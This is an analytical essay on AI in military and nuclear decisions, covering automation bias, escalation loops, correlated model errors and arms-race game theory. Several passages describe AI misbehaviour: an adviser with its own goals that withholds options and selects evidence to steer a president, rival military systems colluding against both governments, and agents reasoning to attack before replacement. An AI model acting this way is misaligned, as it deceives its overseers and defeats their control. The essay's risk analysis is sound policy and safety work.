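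Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a broader sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while greater knowledge and experience reduced this bias. This suggests that militaries could reduce the bias in warning officers through training, but presidents usually have little time for it.

### Too much trust, then too little

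Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. At first people believe it works better than it does, and automation bias is at its worst. After some accidents they trust it less than it deserves, even though it has improved. He compares this "trust gap" to Union generals' preference in the American Civil War for familiar muzzle-loading rifles over better breech-loading ones. Finally, with experience, people's expectations come to match the technology's performance, which he calls calibration.

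Undertrust is also dangerous, because an officer who ignores a good system may miss its correct finding that an alarm is false. But Horowitz notes that a little undertrust might be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

Horowitz's account works best for technologies that people use often and get quick feedback from. A soldier can see every day whether a rifle works. A missile-warning system may give a few false alarms in an officer's career and no real ones, so she can learn how often its alarms are wrong, but not how it would perform in an attack. Horowitz says that his model is notional, and its final stage may never arrive in nuclear warning.

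### An adviser with its own goals

Automation bias can cause harm even when the machine has no bad intent. An adviser with its own goals could do more harm without ever giving a false answer.

A president is choosing how to respond to an attack on a warship. On a scale where higher scores are worse by her own values, secret talks would score 5, a blockade 10, a limited strike 20, doing nothing 30 and a full attack 60. Her AI adviser, whose objective favours the limited strike, presents only three options: doing nothing, a limited strike and a full attack. She weighs them carefully and chooses the strike. Because she made the decision herself, the state has kept its promise of human control.

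The adviser could also select the evidence. If three of ten intelligence reports suggest that an attack is coming and seven suggest that it isn't, the adviser might show the decision-maker the three and only one of the seven. Every report she reads would be genuine. An AI with no goal of its own could also give her an incomplete picture. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that neglect creative solutions. Gaps in those menus are random, and careful staff can find and fix them, but an adviser with a goal would consistently leave out what worked against that goal and might find new ways to do so when staff corrected it.

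The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much information an adviser can convey to a decision-maker who wants something different. In a simple version of their model, a threat has a severity anywhere from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and only the adviser observes it. The president wants a response that matches the severity, and the adviser wants one that is 10 points stronger. She knows the adviser's preference but cannot check its report.

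The adviser can credibly tell her, at most, whether the severity is above or below 30. If it reported exact numbers and she believed them, it would add 10 to each, and if she learned to subtract 10, it would add 20. Once she knows which range the severity is in, she chooses the midpoint, 15 or 65. At a severity of exactly 30, the adviser would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from either. It prefers 15 when the severity is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

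She can believe fewer distinct warnings as the bias grows. The table gives the most informative outcome for each bias. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Adviser's bias | Warnings she can believe | Typical error if she decides | Error if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 25 | 20 |
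| 25 | 1 (no information) | 29 | 25 |

The last column is a problem for defenders of human control, because in every row with a bias the president would make smaller errors by letting the adviser decide. The adviser would then use all its information. As with the air-defence system at the airfield, this stops being true if she is unsure of the bias or if a rare error would be catastrophic, and both conditions hold for nuclear weapons.

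The president in Crawford and Sobel's model also knows how far her adviser's aims differ from hers, which a real president would not. If a real president wrongly trusts her adviser, every response will be 10 points too strong, just as if she had delegated the decision. If she wrongly suspects an honest adviser, she throws away good information. She could not easily learn a fixed correction either, because models' choices in simulated crises changed so much with the country, the deadline or the language. Nobody has reported a case in which an AI adviser deliberately steered a leader's decision on the use of force.

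### Is the final say enough?

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks that leaders will neither hand over the decision to launch nuclear weapons nor blindly follow a machine against their own judgement, because political leaders are usually self-confident and authoritarian ones guard their power most closely. China's rules give launch authority only to the chairman of the Central Military Commission. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published to suppliers, which found none concerning nuclear decisions.

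This argument is persuasive about launch authority, although a military is unlikely to disclose its most secret projects. It is weaker on advice. A machine can influence a leader who still follows her own judgement, as the president who chose the limited strike did throughout. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect decision-support systems to affect choices about going to war while humans remain the final arbiters. They worry most that leaders will mistake a system's fluent output for reasoned judgement and therefore defer to it.

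AI is also already close to nuclear command. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" for analysing large streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), which quotes him, argues that greater speed may endanger human oversight of both plans and decisions.

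Horowitz argues instead that the president has longer to think if software recognises a launch sooner. In an invented example, missiles will arrive 20 minutes after detection. Staff need 6 minutes to confirm the warning, 4 to reach the president and 5 to transmit her orders, which leaves her 5 to decide. AI that confirms the warning in 1 minute would double her time to 10.

The gain may not last. Singer puts the traditional decision window at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and expects hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors, to cut it to less than 10. If such a weapon in the example arrived 12 minutes after detection, the president would have 2 minutes with the AI and none without it. She would need the AI to have any choice, but in 2 minutes she could do little except accept or reject what was on the screen. Singer adds that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the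 Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days and had time to discard them.

Human control therefore helps most when the person has time and information that the machine lacks. Petrov had little time, but he had his own reason to doubt the alarm.

### Making control real

The European Leadership Network argues that leaders must at least know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

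The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) recommends separating early-warning systems from those that authorise launch, with a person carrying information from one to the other. This would prevent a false warning from triggering a launch automatically. The rule is sensible and each state could adopt it alone, but it achieves little against bad advice if the person simply repeats what the warning system displays.

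She would do better with a second, independent source of warning. In the peacetime example, a second sensor with the same error rates would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks but repeat only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real would rise from 1 per cent with one sensor to 91 per cent when both agree. If the sensors shared a flaw, so that the second repeated half of the false alarms, the chance would be only 2 per cent. Two AI models trained on the same simulated attacks could easily share such a flaw. A model also should not be given another's conclusion before it produces its own. In the thesis experiment, GPT-4, now a very old model, launched in four of ten runs when given the faulty AI assessment and in none without it.

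The two-person rule has a similar weakness. If two officers would each accept a false alarm 30 per cent of the time, and they judged independently, both would accept it 9 per cent of the time. If both rely on the same display, the figure could be close to 30 per cent. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulator followed wrong automated advice as often as people working alone. The rule still protects against a rogue officer, but to protect against a misleading adviser, one of the two should work from the raw data and list her own options before seeing the AI's.

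Fail-safe reviews, in which states check whether their safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken nuclear use still work, would look for such weaknesses in advance. The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) urged the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises to consider a joint statement supporting these reviews. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says the reviews should test whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs and whether people can still interrupt automated processes. It also says states should repeat the reviews as the technology changes.

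A good review would also test the staff. Examiners could feed a false warning into an exercise and see who questions it. This might cure automation bias, as an early mistake did in the thesis experiment, but examiners would have to check that officers still respond to genuine warnings. Finding a biased AI adviser is harder, since it might behave well whenever it recognised an exercise. Reviews also do little to reassure a rival, who cannot see the results.

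To put the principle of human control into practice, states would need to agree on what it means. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a shared definition, so that the United States and China do not use the same words for different levels of machine autonomy. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no time frame, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

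Longer decision times would do more than any of these measures, because every other check takes time. One way to gain time is de-alerting, or keeping weapons in a condition that requires hours or days of preparation before launch. But in a crisis, each side might rush to prepare first and interpret the other's preparations as an attack.

A simpler option for a state with missile submarines is to retaliate only after nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory. A false alarm could then pass without a launch, and the president would not have to decide within minutes whether the AI was right. In a real attack, the state would probably lose its land-based missiles and the president might be killed, so the state would also need a successor who could send orders to the submarines.

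## When AI systems on opposing sides respond to each other

A government can slow its own decisions, but not its rival's. If both sides have automated part of their response, each system reacts to what the other has just done. Before a crisis, neither government can test how the two systems will interact, because each has only its own.

### A loop that grows

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give the example of automated border patrols that accidentally start firing on one another. Suppose one of country B's patrol vehicles fires by mistake and does 1 unit of damage. A's system answers each unit of force it receives with 1.2 units, and B's answers each unit with 0.9. A therefore fires 1.2, B replies with 1.08, A with about 1.30, and so on. Each full round multiplies the force by

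1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08.

The force doubles after nine rounds and reaches ten times its original level after 30. If B instead answered each unit with 0.8, the product of the two sides' response ratios would be 0.96 and the exchange would slowly die out. One mistaken shot would still have led B to fire 25 units in total and A to fire 30.

In the growing exchange, B always replies with less force than it received. Officials who reviewed only B's system would call it restrained. But the product of the two numbers determines whether the exchange grows, and each side knows only its own number.

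Automation makes the loop faster. If officers took six hours for each round, the force would double in a little over two days, and leaders would have time to see the pattern and stop it. If machines took ten seconds, the force would double in 90 seconds and reach ten times its original level in five minutes.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish accidental escalation, which a state never intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but does not realise that it is crossing a rival's red line. The border exchange starts with an accident, but then both systems do what their designers intended. Horowitz and colleagues think that the need to fight at machine speed could make unintended escalation more likely. They also point out that there are no known accidental wars, and that past accidents raised tensions without leading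 to escalation. But people decided how to respond to those accidents, so the record is less reassuring about machines.

Real forces would not follow this arithmetic for long, since ammunition runs out and a sensible designer would set an upper limit. But small errors can also start a loop that nobody designed. Suppose both sides set their systems to answer each unit of damage with 0.95 units. The product of the two rates is about 0.90, so the exchange dies out. If each system overestimates the damage it has received by 10 per cent, it actually answers each unit with 1.045, the product rises to 1.09, and the exchange escalates. If only one of them overestimates, the product is 0.99 and the exchange still dies out.

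### The flash crash of 2010

A loop of this kind has already happened in the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the main American share indices, which had been falling all day, dropped a further 5 to 6 per cent in minutes and then recovered almost as fast. American regulators traced the drop to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts. It was set to sell faster when trading was heavier, whatever the price. Fast-trading programs at other firms bought contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which made trading heavier, so the first program sold faster still. Some economists think the regulators put too much of the blame on the selling program. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds.

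The crash differs from war in several ways, most of which suggest that a war would be worse. The exchanges could halt trading for everyone at once, but no comparable body can halt two armies. The exchanges also later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone. And a falling price attracts buyers who think shares have become cheap, while mounting losses in a war may make each side fight harder.

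War is safer in one respect, because most weapons take time to reach their targets. A missile takes minutes and a ship takes days, which gives people a chance to intervene. The comparison therefore fits cyberattacks, jamming and close-range air defence much better than an exchange of long-range missiles.

### Misreading the same event

Overestimating damage can cause a loop only if both systems make that mistake at the same time. This is more likely if rivals use models with similar training. In the Iran war, American planners used Claude, and an Iran-linked group reportedly did too.

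Suppose a third country launches a research rocket, and each rival's warning system has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for the other's missile. If the errors are independent, both systems make the mistake 1 per cent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, both do so 6.4 per cent of the time (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064). When both systems err, each side would start preparing for war and see the other doing the same, which would seem to confirm the false alarm.

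Shared errors also have an advantage, because they lower the chance that at least one side makes the mistake from 19 to 13.6 per cent. False alarms would be less frequent, but in nearly half of them both sides would make the mistake, so neither would have a calm opponent to correct it.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Rivals that each buy the best model they can get may therefore end up with models that make similar mistakes.

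Checking one model against several others may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of 15 small models making rough numerical estimates had a correlation of about 0.65 after allowing for extreme values. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

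In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure is also weaker evidence that the models forecast alike than it looks, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happened, the errors of two people who picked their forecasts at random between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of 0.75.

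All of these tests used written questions, some of which probably had wrong answers that would also tempt people. A warning system trained on secret radar data could make quite different errors from a rival system, and outsiders cannot compare their errors. The evidence is more relevant to language models that summarise intelligence or advise on what an opponent intends.

### Whether similar systems predict each other

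Similar training might also help A's model predict when B's model will mistake a planned exercise for an attack, so that A can warn B or move the exercise. But A could also use this ability to find a manoeuvre that B's model would overlook.

There is little evidence that similar models predict each other better than dissimilar ones do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and found that most cooperated at least as much with copies of themselves as with other models. They may have predicted what their copies would do, or cooperative models may simply have been paired with equally cooperative copies. Payne's nuclear games add little evidence because each model played a copy of itself only once. Even an exact copy may be hard to predict, since the models that Jensen and colleagues tested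 often gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

### Models that could attack each other

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models play 320 short games. In each period every agent either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes are attacking while the other does nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. The games last at most ten periods, but the agents know this in only one version. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played every version 20 times.

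| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with only one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 25 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 65 of 80 (81%) | 59 | 14 |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 28 |
| Two agents, able to send messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 | 27 |

Chupilkin takes the second row as support for the view that a world of several great powers is less stable than a world of two. Part of the rise in the war rate is expected because a third player could also attack. If each model's agents had attacked independently and as often as in the two-player games, the rate would have risen from 65 to about 71 per cent. Most of the remaining rise came from Claude Sonnet, which never went to war in the basic game but did so in 30 per cent of the three-player games.

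Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect. With that knowledge, even Sonnet went to war every time. In the last period an agent has no future peace to protect, so it does better to attack. If both agents expect that, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. GPT-5 and Gemini wrote out this reasoning in their private notes. A military system that knew when it would be replaced might reason the same way if it cared about nothing after that date.

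Almost all the wars began in the first period, whether or not the agents could send messages. Agents could not read each other's messages until the second period, so what they wrote cannot explain most of the difference between the two sets of games. Some agents seem to have waited because they knew they would be able to talk. Messages did not reduce one-sided attacks, but they cut the number of games in which both agents attacked from 27 to 7. This suggests that being able to communicate mainly reduces the fear of being struck first.

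Because any attack ends the game, the agents never had to retaliate or count their losses. The results therefore can't show how a response loop would develop or whether the threat of retaliation would have prevented the first attack.

### Restraint in repeated meetings

In pricing experiments, an agent that undercuts its rival can expect the rival to retaliate by undercutting it. The best-known experiment is by Fish and colleagues, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) summarises and partly repeats it. Two GPT-4 agents, each told to maximise its own long-run profit, set prices for competing products over 300 periods. They could not communicate and were not told to collude, but their prices rose above the competitive level and sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. When the experimenters inserted worries about a price war into an agent's notes and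 reran the game from that point, the agent charged more.

Garra found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with one wording of the instructions and 29 per cent with another. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompts optimised for profit made collusion steadier and the collusion carried over to new market settings.

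*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what breaks collusion between agents built on DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were instructed to value long-term profits.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
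| One patient agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2 to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Rival patrols that meet every week are in a similar position to these sellers. Suppose restraint is worth 3 to each system at every meeting. Harassing a restrained rival is worth 5 once, but every later meeting is then worth only 1, because the rival harasses back. If δ is the probability that another meeting will follow, restraint pays when

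3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 0.5.

Unspoken restraint is therefore plausible on a patrol line, but much less so when a surprise attack could win a war. If the attack were worth 50, δ would have to be at least 0.96, even if the victim could still harass the attacker afterwards.

Rival militaries would also lack much of what helped the pricing agents keep prices high. They hide data from each other, and may plan over different periods and use different algorithms. These conditions, which protect customers in a market, would undermine the restraint that protects both sides in a military rivalry.

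### Programs that can read each other

Two states could instead try to build restraint into the programs themselves. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that programs able to read each other can cooperate even if they meet only once. Suppose two states face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both hold fire and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim 0. Now let each state submit a program that can read the other's before it acts. Both submit this rule:

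*If the other program is identical to this one, hold fire. Otherwise, attack.*

The programs match, so both hold fire and each state gets 3. If one state submitted a different program, the other state's program would attack, and the state that switched would get at most 1. Neither state gains by changing its program alone, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium.

This rule is fragile, because one extra space in the text would start a war. Later designs look at what the other program does instead of how it is written. One holds fire only if it can prove that the other will hold fire against it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs will both find the proof if they can search through long enough ones, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another design, which usually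 simulates the other program to see what it will do. On a small fraction of occasions it holds fire without running the simulation, which prevents an endless chain of simulations inside simulations.

Commitments like these would serve both governments. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI could help write nuclear disarmament contracts that bind each state only if the others also commit.

The main difficulty is knowing what the other side has installed. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, examine programs that have only partial information about each other. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the stable outcomes are the same as with no inspection. For example, inspectors might watch a rival's system pass 1,000 agreed test crises. If the rival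 could install a system that passed those tests but attacked in any other crisis, the inspection would give neither side a reason to hold fire.

Reading an opponent's code would reveal more, but models still make mistakes when they read code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best model correctly predicted 88 per cent of the time whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. Strategies with a random element were harder to predict. Agents told to deceive wrote some programs that included feints, but these programs did not score much higher than their opponents.

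A large neural network is much harder to read than these short programs. The method is better suited to a simple rule placed between an AI system and its weapons, such as one that blocks fire into a border zone unless fire has come out of it. Both sides could read such a rule in full, but they would still have to confirm that it was in use.

### Collusion against both governments

In the pricing experiments, collusion benefited the firms that the agents worked for and harmed the firms' customers. If military systems on opposing sides coordinated to serve their own goals in a way that neither government wanted, they would be colluding against the governments they worked for. No such case is known. The Hugging Face agents coordinated in ways their developer had forbidden, but they all had the same developer and were not rivals.

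Two systems could gain from colluding even if their goals differed. Suppose A's system has the goal of getting more computing power and B's has the goal of a high score for interceptions. Frequent minor border incidents would serve both goals, because A's government would respond by buying computers and B's system would have more aircraft to intercept. The governments would pay for the incidents and bear the risk that an incident started a war.

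Each system could observe whether the incidents happened as agreed, but it would have trouble verifying who had proposed the deal. The offer might come from the rival's intelligence officers or from its own side's testers. If a system would gain 20 from the deal but lose 100 if discovered, it should accept only if it puts the chance of a trap below one in six. Governments could keep that chance higher by regularly sending false offers. Garra's results also favour changing what the agents stand to gain. Warning the pricing agents against collusion lowered prices but did not eliminate the problem, whereas charging them for the expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level.

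Two copies of one model might cooperate without exchanging offers, because each could predict that the other would reach the same conclusion, much as Tennenholtz's program cooperates with its exact copy. This possibility, like the danger of shared errors, gives states a reason to avoid using the same model a rival uses.

Openness makes both kinds of cooperation easier. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when they had more information about each other, which the team treats as a warning about collusion. States that wanted verifiable commitments could reduce the risk of collusion by letting human inspectors read the AI systems' code while preventing the systems from reading each other's.

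### Delays, limits and channels

One side can slow a response loop by itself, because every round needs a reply from both. Suppose A's system in the border example waits ten minutes before it fires back, while B's still takes seconds. The force used then takes about an hour and a half to double instead of 90 seconds. The delay should apply only to fire aimed at B's forces. A could still shoot down incoming drones at once, since interception gives B's system nothing to respond to. The delay would put A at a disadvantage if B's forces could destroy A's weapons within the ten minutes, and a commander who expected this would want to switch it off.

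A can also limit how strongly its system replies. If B answers each unit with 0.9, the exchange dies out as long as A answers each unit with less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A could therefore hit back harder than it was hit without causing the exchange to grow. But it would have to know B's figure, which B could change quickly.

A fixed budget works without that knowledge. If A's system may fire no more than 10 units before a person authorises more, its seventh reply would exceed the limit, about a minute into the exchange. The firing would then stop, because B's system would have nothing new to answer. But a rival that learned the limit might provoke the system into using up its budget and then attack. Keeping the exact figure secret would make this harder and have little downside, because the limit works even if B does not know about it.

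The two sides would have to agree on a shared pause like the one that halted the futures market. Both could program their systems to stop returning fire for several minutes after a first exchange. Each would worry that the other had kept a second system outside the agreement, but that risk would be easier to accept on a remote border, where a few minutes' disadvantage would not decide a war.

Commanders could use the pause to talk. B might explain that the first shot was a mistake and that it had shut down the vehicle. Machines could send that message in seconds, along with the vehicle's position so that A could check the claim. A government planning an attack would send a similar message, so physical evidence matters more than speed. A channel between commands can stop a loop only if the officers who answer it have authority to halt their own systems.

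## Arms races and the pressure to delegate

A government that makes its AI wait before returning fire puts itself at a disadvantage if its rival does not do the same, and it usually cannot tell whether its rival has done so. This uncertainty can lead two governments to give AI more authority than either thinks wise.

### Why states that distrust AI might still use it

Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to let AI control part of their forces. If both leave the decisions to people, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one delegates, its forces react faster, so it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both delegate, neither has the advantage and crises become harder to manage, so each gets 2.

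This is another prisoner's dilemma, because each government gets 4 instead of 3 by delegating if its rival restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival delegates. Both therefore delegate and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 from mutual restraint. This can happen even if neither government trusts AI or wants a war.

These payoffs assume that the AI does what its government wants. Suppose instead that a state that delegates loses *c* because its own system is misaligned. Delegating then earns 4 − *c* against a restrained rival and 2 − *c* against a delegating one. If *c* is above 1, restraint is better in both cases, so each state would hold back out of self-interest, without a treaty.

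A race therefore happens only if *c* is small or leaders believe it is. Suppose a serious failure would do a state 50 units of damage and has a 3 per cent chance of happening, so *c* is 1.5. If both governments think the chance is 1 per cent, they estimate *c* at 0.5 and delegate. Each then actually gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The break-even chance of failure is 2 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule, a government would need 150 realistic trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that its system's chance of failure was below that level.

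The more states there are, the more likely one of them is to make this mistake. Suppose the true value of *c* is 1.5 and five governments each estimate it, with independent, unbiased errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each has a 16 per cent chance of putting *c* below 1, but the chance that at least one does is 58 per cent. In that case, the most optimistic government delegates, and its rival's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

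Leaders may not be so careless. Horowitz argues that militaries want weapons that work, and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. The difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is already one of the main obstacles to the American military adopting it. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy algorithms that still have serious safety problems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is more pessimistic. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he predicts that deadly AI mistakes "will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

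### When the rival also pays

A misaligned AI could also harm the rival, for example by starting a war. The table shows what one state gets under four assumptions about the harm.

| Cost of misalignment | Both restrain | It delegates alone | It restrains alone | Both delegate | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Delegate |
| 1.5 to the state that delegates | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Restrain |
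| 0.6 to the state that delegates and 0.6 to its rival | 3 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Delegate |
| 1.5 to each state, but only if both delegate | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | The opposite of its rival's choice |

In the third row, each AI does 0.6 units of harm to its own state and 0.6 to the rival. A state would hold back if it bore all 1.2 units of the harm its AI does, but it bears only half. It also suffers 0.6 from the rival's AI, whatever it does itself. Harm to the rival therefore makes the race more destructive without giving either state a reason to leave it, though it raises the value to each state of the other's restraint from 2 to 2.6.

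The fourth row, the game of chicken, fits a response loop between two automated systems. A state that delegates first and lets its rival see that it has done so can expect the rival to hold back. Both states may therefore hurry to delegate first, before either has finished testing.

Recent statements suggest that American leaders see a large prize for the winner of the AI race. President Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). In September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says an understanding with China on human involvement in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition".

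If better AI raised the payoff from delegating alone from 4 to 6, restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did only if *c* exceeded 3. Better AI might also be safer, which would lower *c*, but a government could easily notice the gain in speed long before it could measure the change in risk.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In the delegation game, a state either delegates or does not. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build powerful AI that instead choose how much safety to give up. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its progress is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the most progress builds the AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level.

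A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a team that wins safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader took every precaution, the follower could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.7. The leader may therefore have to take fewer precautions. The highest safety level it can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is the gap divided by the enmity, *e*. With *e* = 1 this is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With *e* = 0.4 it is 0.75, so the chance is 25 per cent. At that level, the follower could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.45, and losing is worth the same to it (0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45). If *e* is 0.3 or less, the leader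 can take every precaution.

The two models differ on whether fear of a disaster is enough to stop a race. In the delegation game, a state that expects to lose more than 1 from its own AI holds back. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the disaster destroys everything the teams value, but a team that slows down may only let a less careful team win. The delegation game seems closer to the choice of whether to automate a missile battery, because a state that declines to automate still avoids the risks of automating its own battery. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is closer to a race for AI that would make one country dominant.

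A surprising result in their paper is that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose *e* is 1 and the two teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the average chance is 67 per cent, because teams that know they are nearly level cut safety sharply. This result concerns only information about capability. Teams that could see and respond to each other's precautions might agree to keep them.

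### Confidence in the second strike

Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. If a state expects its missiles to survive an attack and its orders to get through without AI, it has little to gain from delegating to get a faster or more automatic response.

The rival in the earlier example, with 40 to gain from an attack and 100 to lose from retaliation, holds back if it puts the chance of retaliation above 40 per cent. Suppose it faces two defenders. The first defender's forces have a 95 per cent chance of surviving an attack, and its order to retaliate has a 95 per cent chance of getting through, so retaliation is about 90 per cent likely. Automation could raise this figure slightly, but the rival would hold back anyway. The second defender's forces have a 60 per cent chance of surviving,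 and its order has a 50 per cent chance of getting through, so retaliation is 30 per cent likely. If an automated system raised the order's chance of getting through to 90 per cent, retaliation would become 54 per cent likely, enough to deter the attack. Only the weaker state needs automation to deter the rival, which gives it a reason to accept the risk of a false launch.

Better tracking by the rival could put the secure state in a worse position than the weak one. If the probability that its forces would survive an attack fell from 0.95 to 0.4, retaliation could be at most 40 per cent likely, even with a machine that never failed to send the order. The state would then be tempted to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles arrived. It would have minutes to judge whether the warning was real, and might use AI for that too. A state that tracks a rival's missiles can therefore raise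 its own risk of being attacked by mistake, by pushing the rival towards a faster and more error-prone launch system.

The evidence for Horowitz's argument consists of a few cases. The US Air Force decided against an uncrewed version of the B-21 bomber. In 2016 Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said he preferred a crewed version because "I like the man in the loop". Russia, which sees its conventional forces as inferior, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. The Soviet Union, which built Perimeter, also fits the argument, since Viktor Surikov described Soviet fears that its missiles might not survive an attack. Horowitz suggests that states such as North Korea and Pakistan may be more tempted by automation than the United States is.

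But Surikov also said that a Soviet marshal rejected the fully automatic trigger, so doubts about survival did not decide the matter. Russia has missile submarines and a large arsenal. If the only evidence that it lacks confidence in these forces is its interest in Poseidon, then using that lack of confidence to explain Poseidon is circular. A proper test would need separate evidence of what leaders believed about their forces. Horowitz treats his argument as an empirical question for the years ahead.

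He also notes that autocrats may distrust their soldiers and prefer robotic units that a few loyalists can run from a central post. This would give them a reason to automate even if their forces were secure. But an AI with its own goals would also be an unreliable subordinate.

### How good the tracking would have to be

Drones and sensors might expose mobile launchers and submarines, but an attacker has to find nearly all of them at the same time. Suppose a state has 40 mobile launchers, and an attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each. On average four would survive, and the chance of destroying all 40 is only 1.5 per cent. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 40 rises to 67 per cent. Most of the danger therefore comes with the last few improvements in tracking, so a state that looked safe could quickly lose its security.

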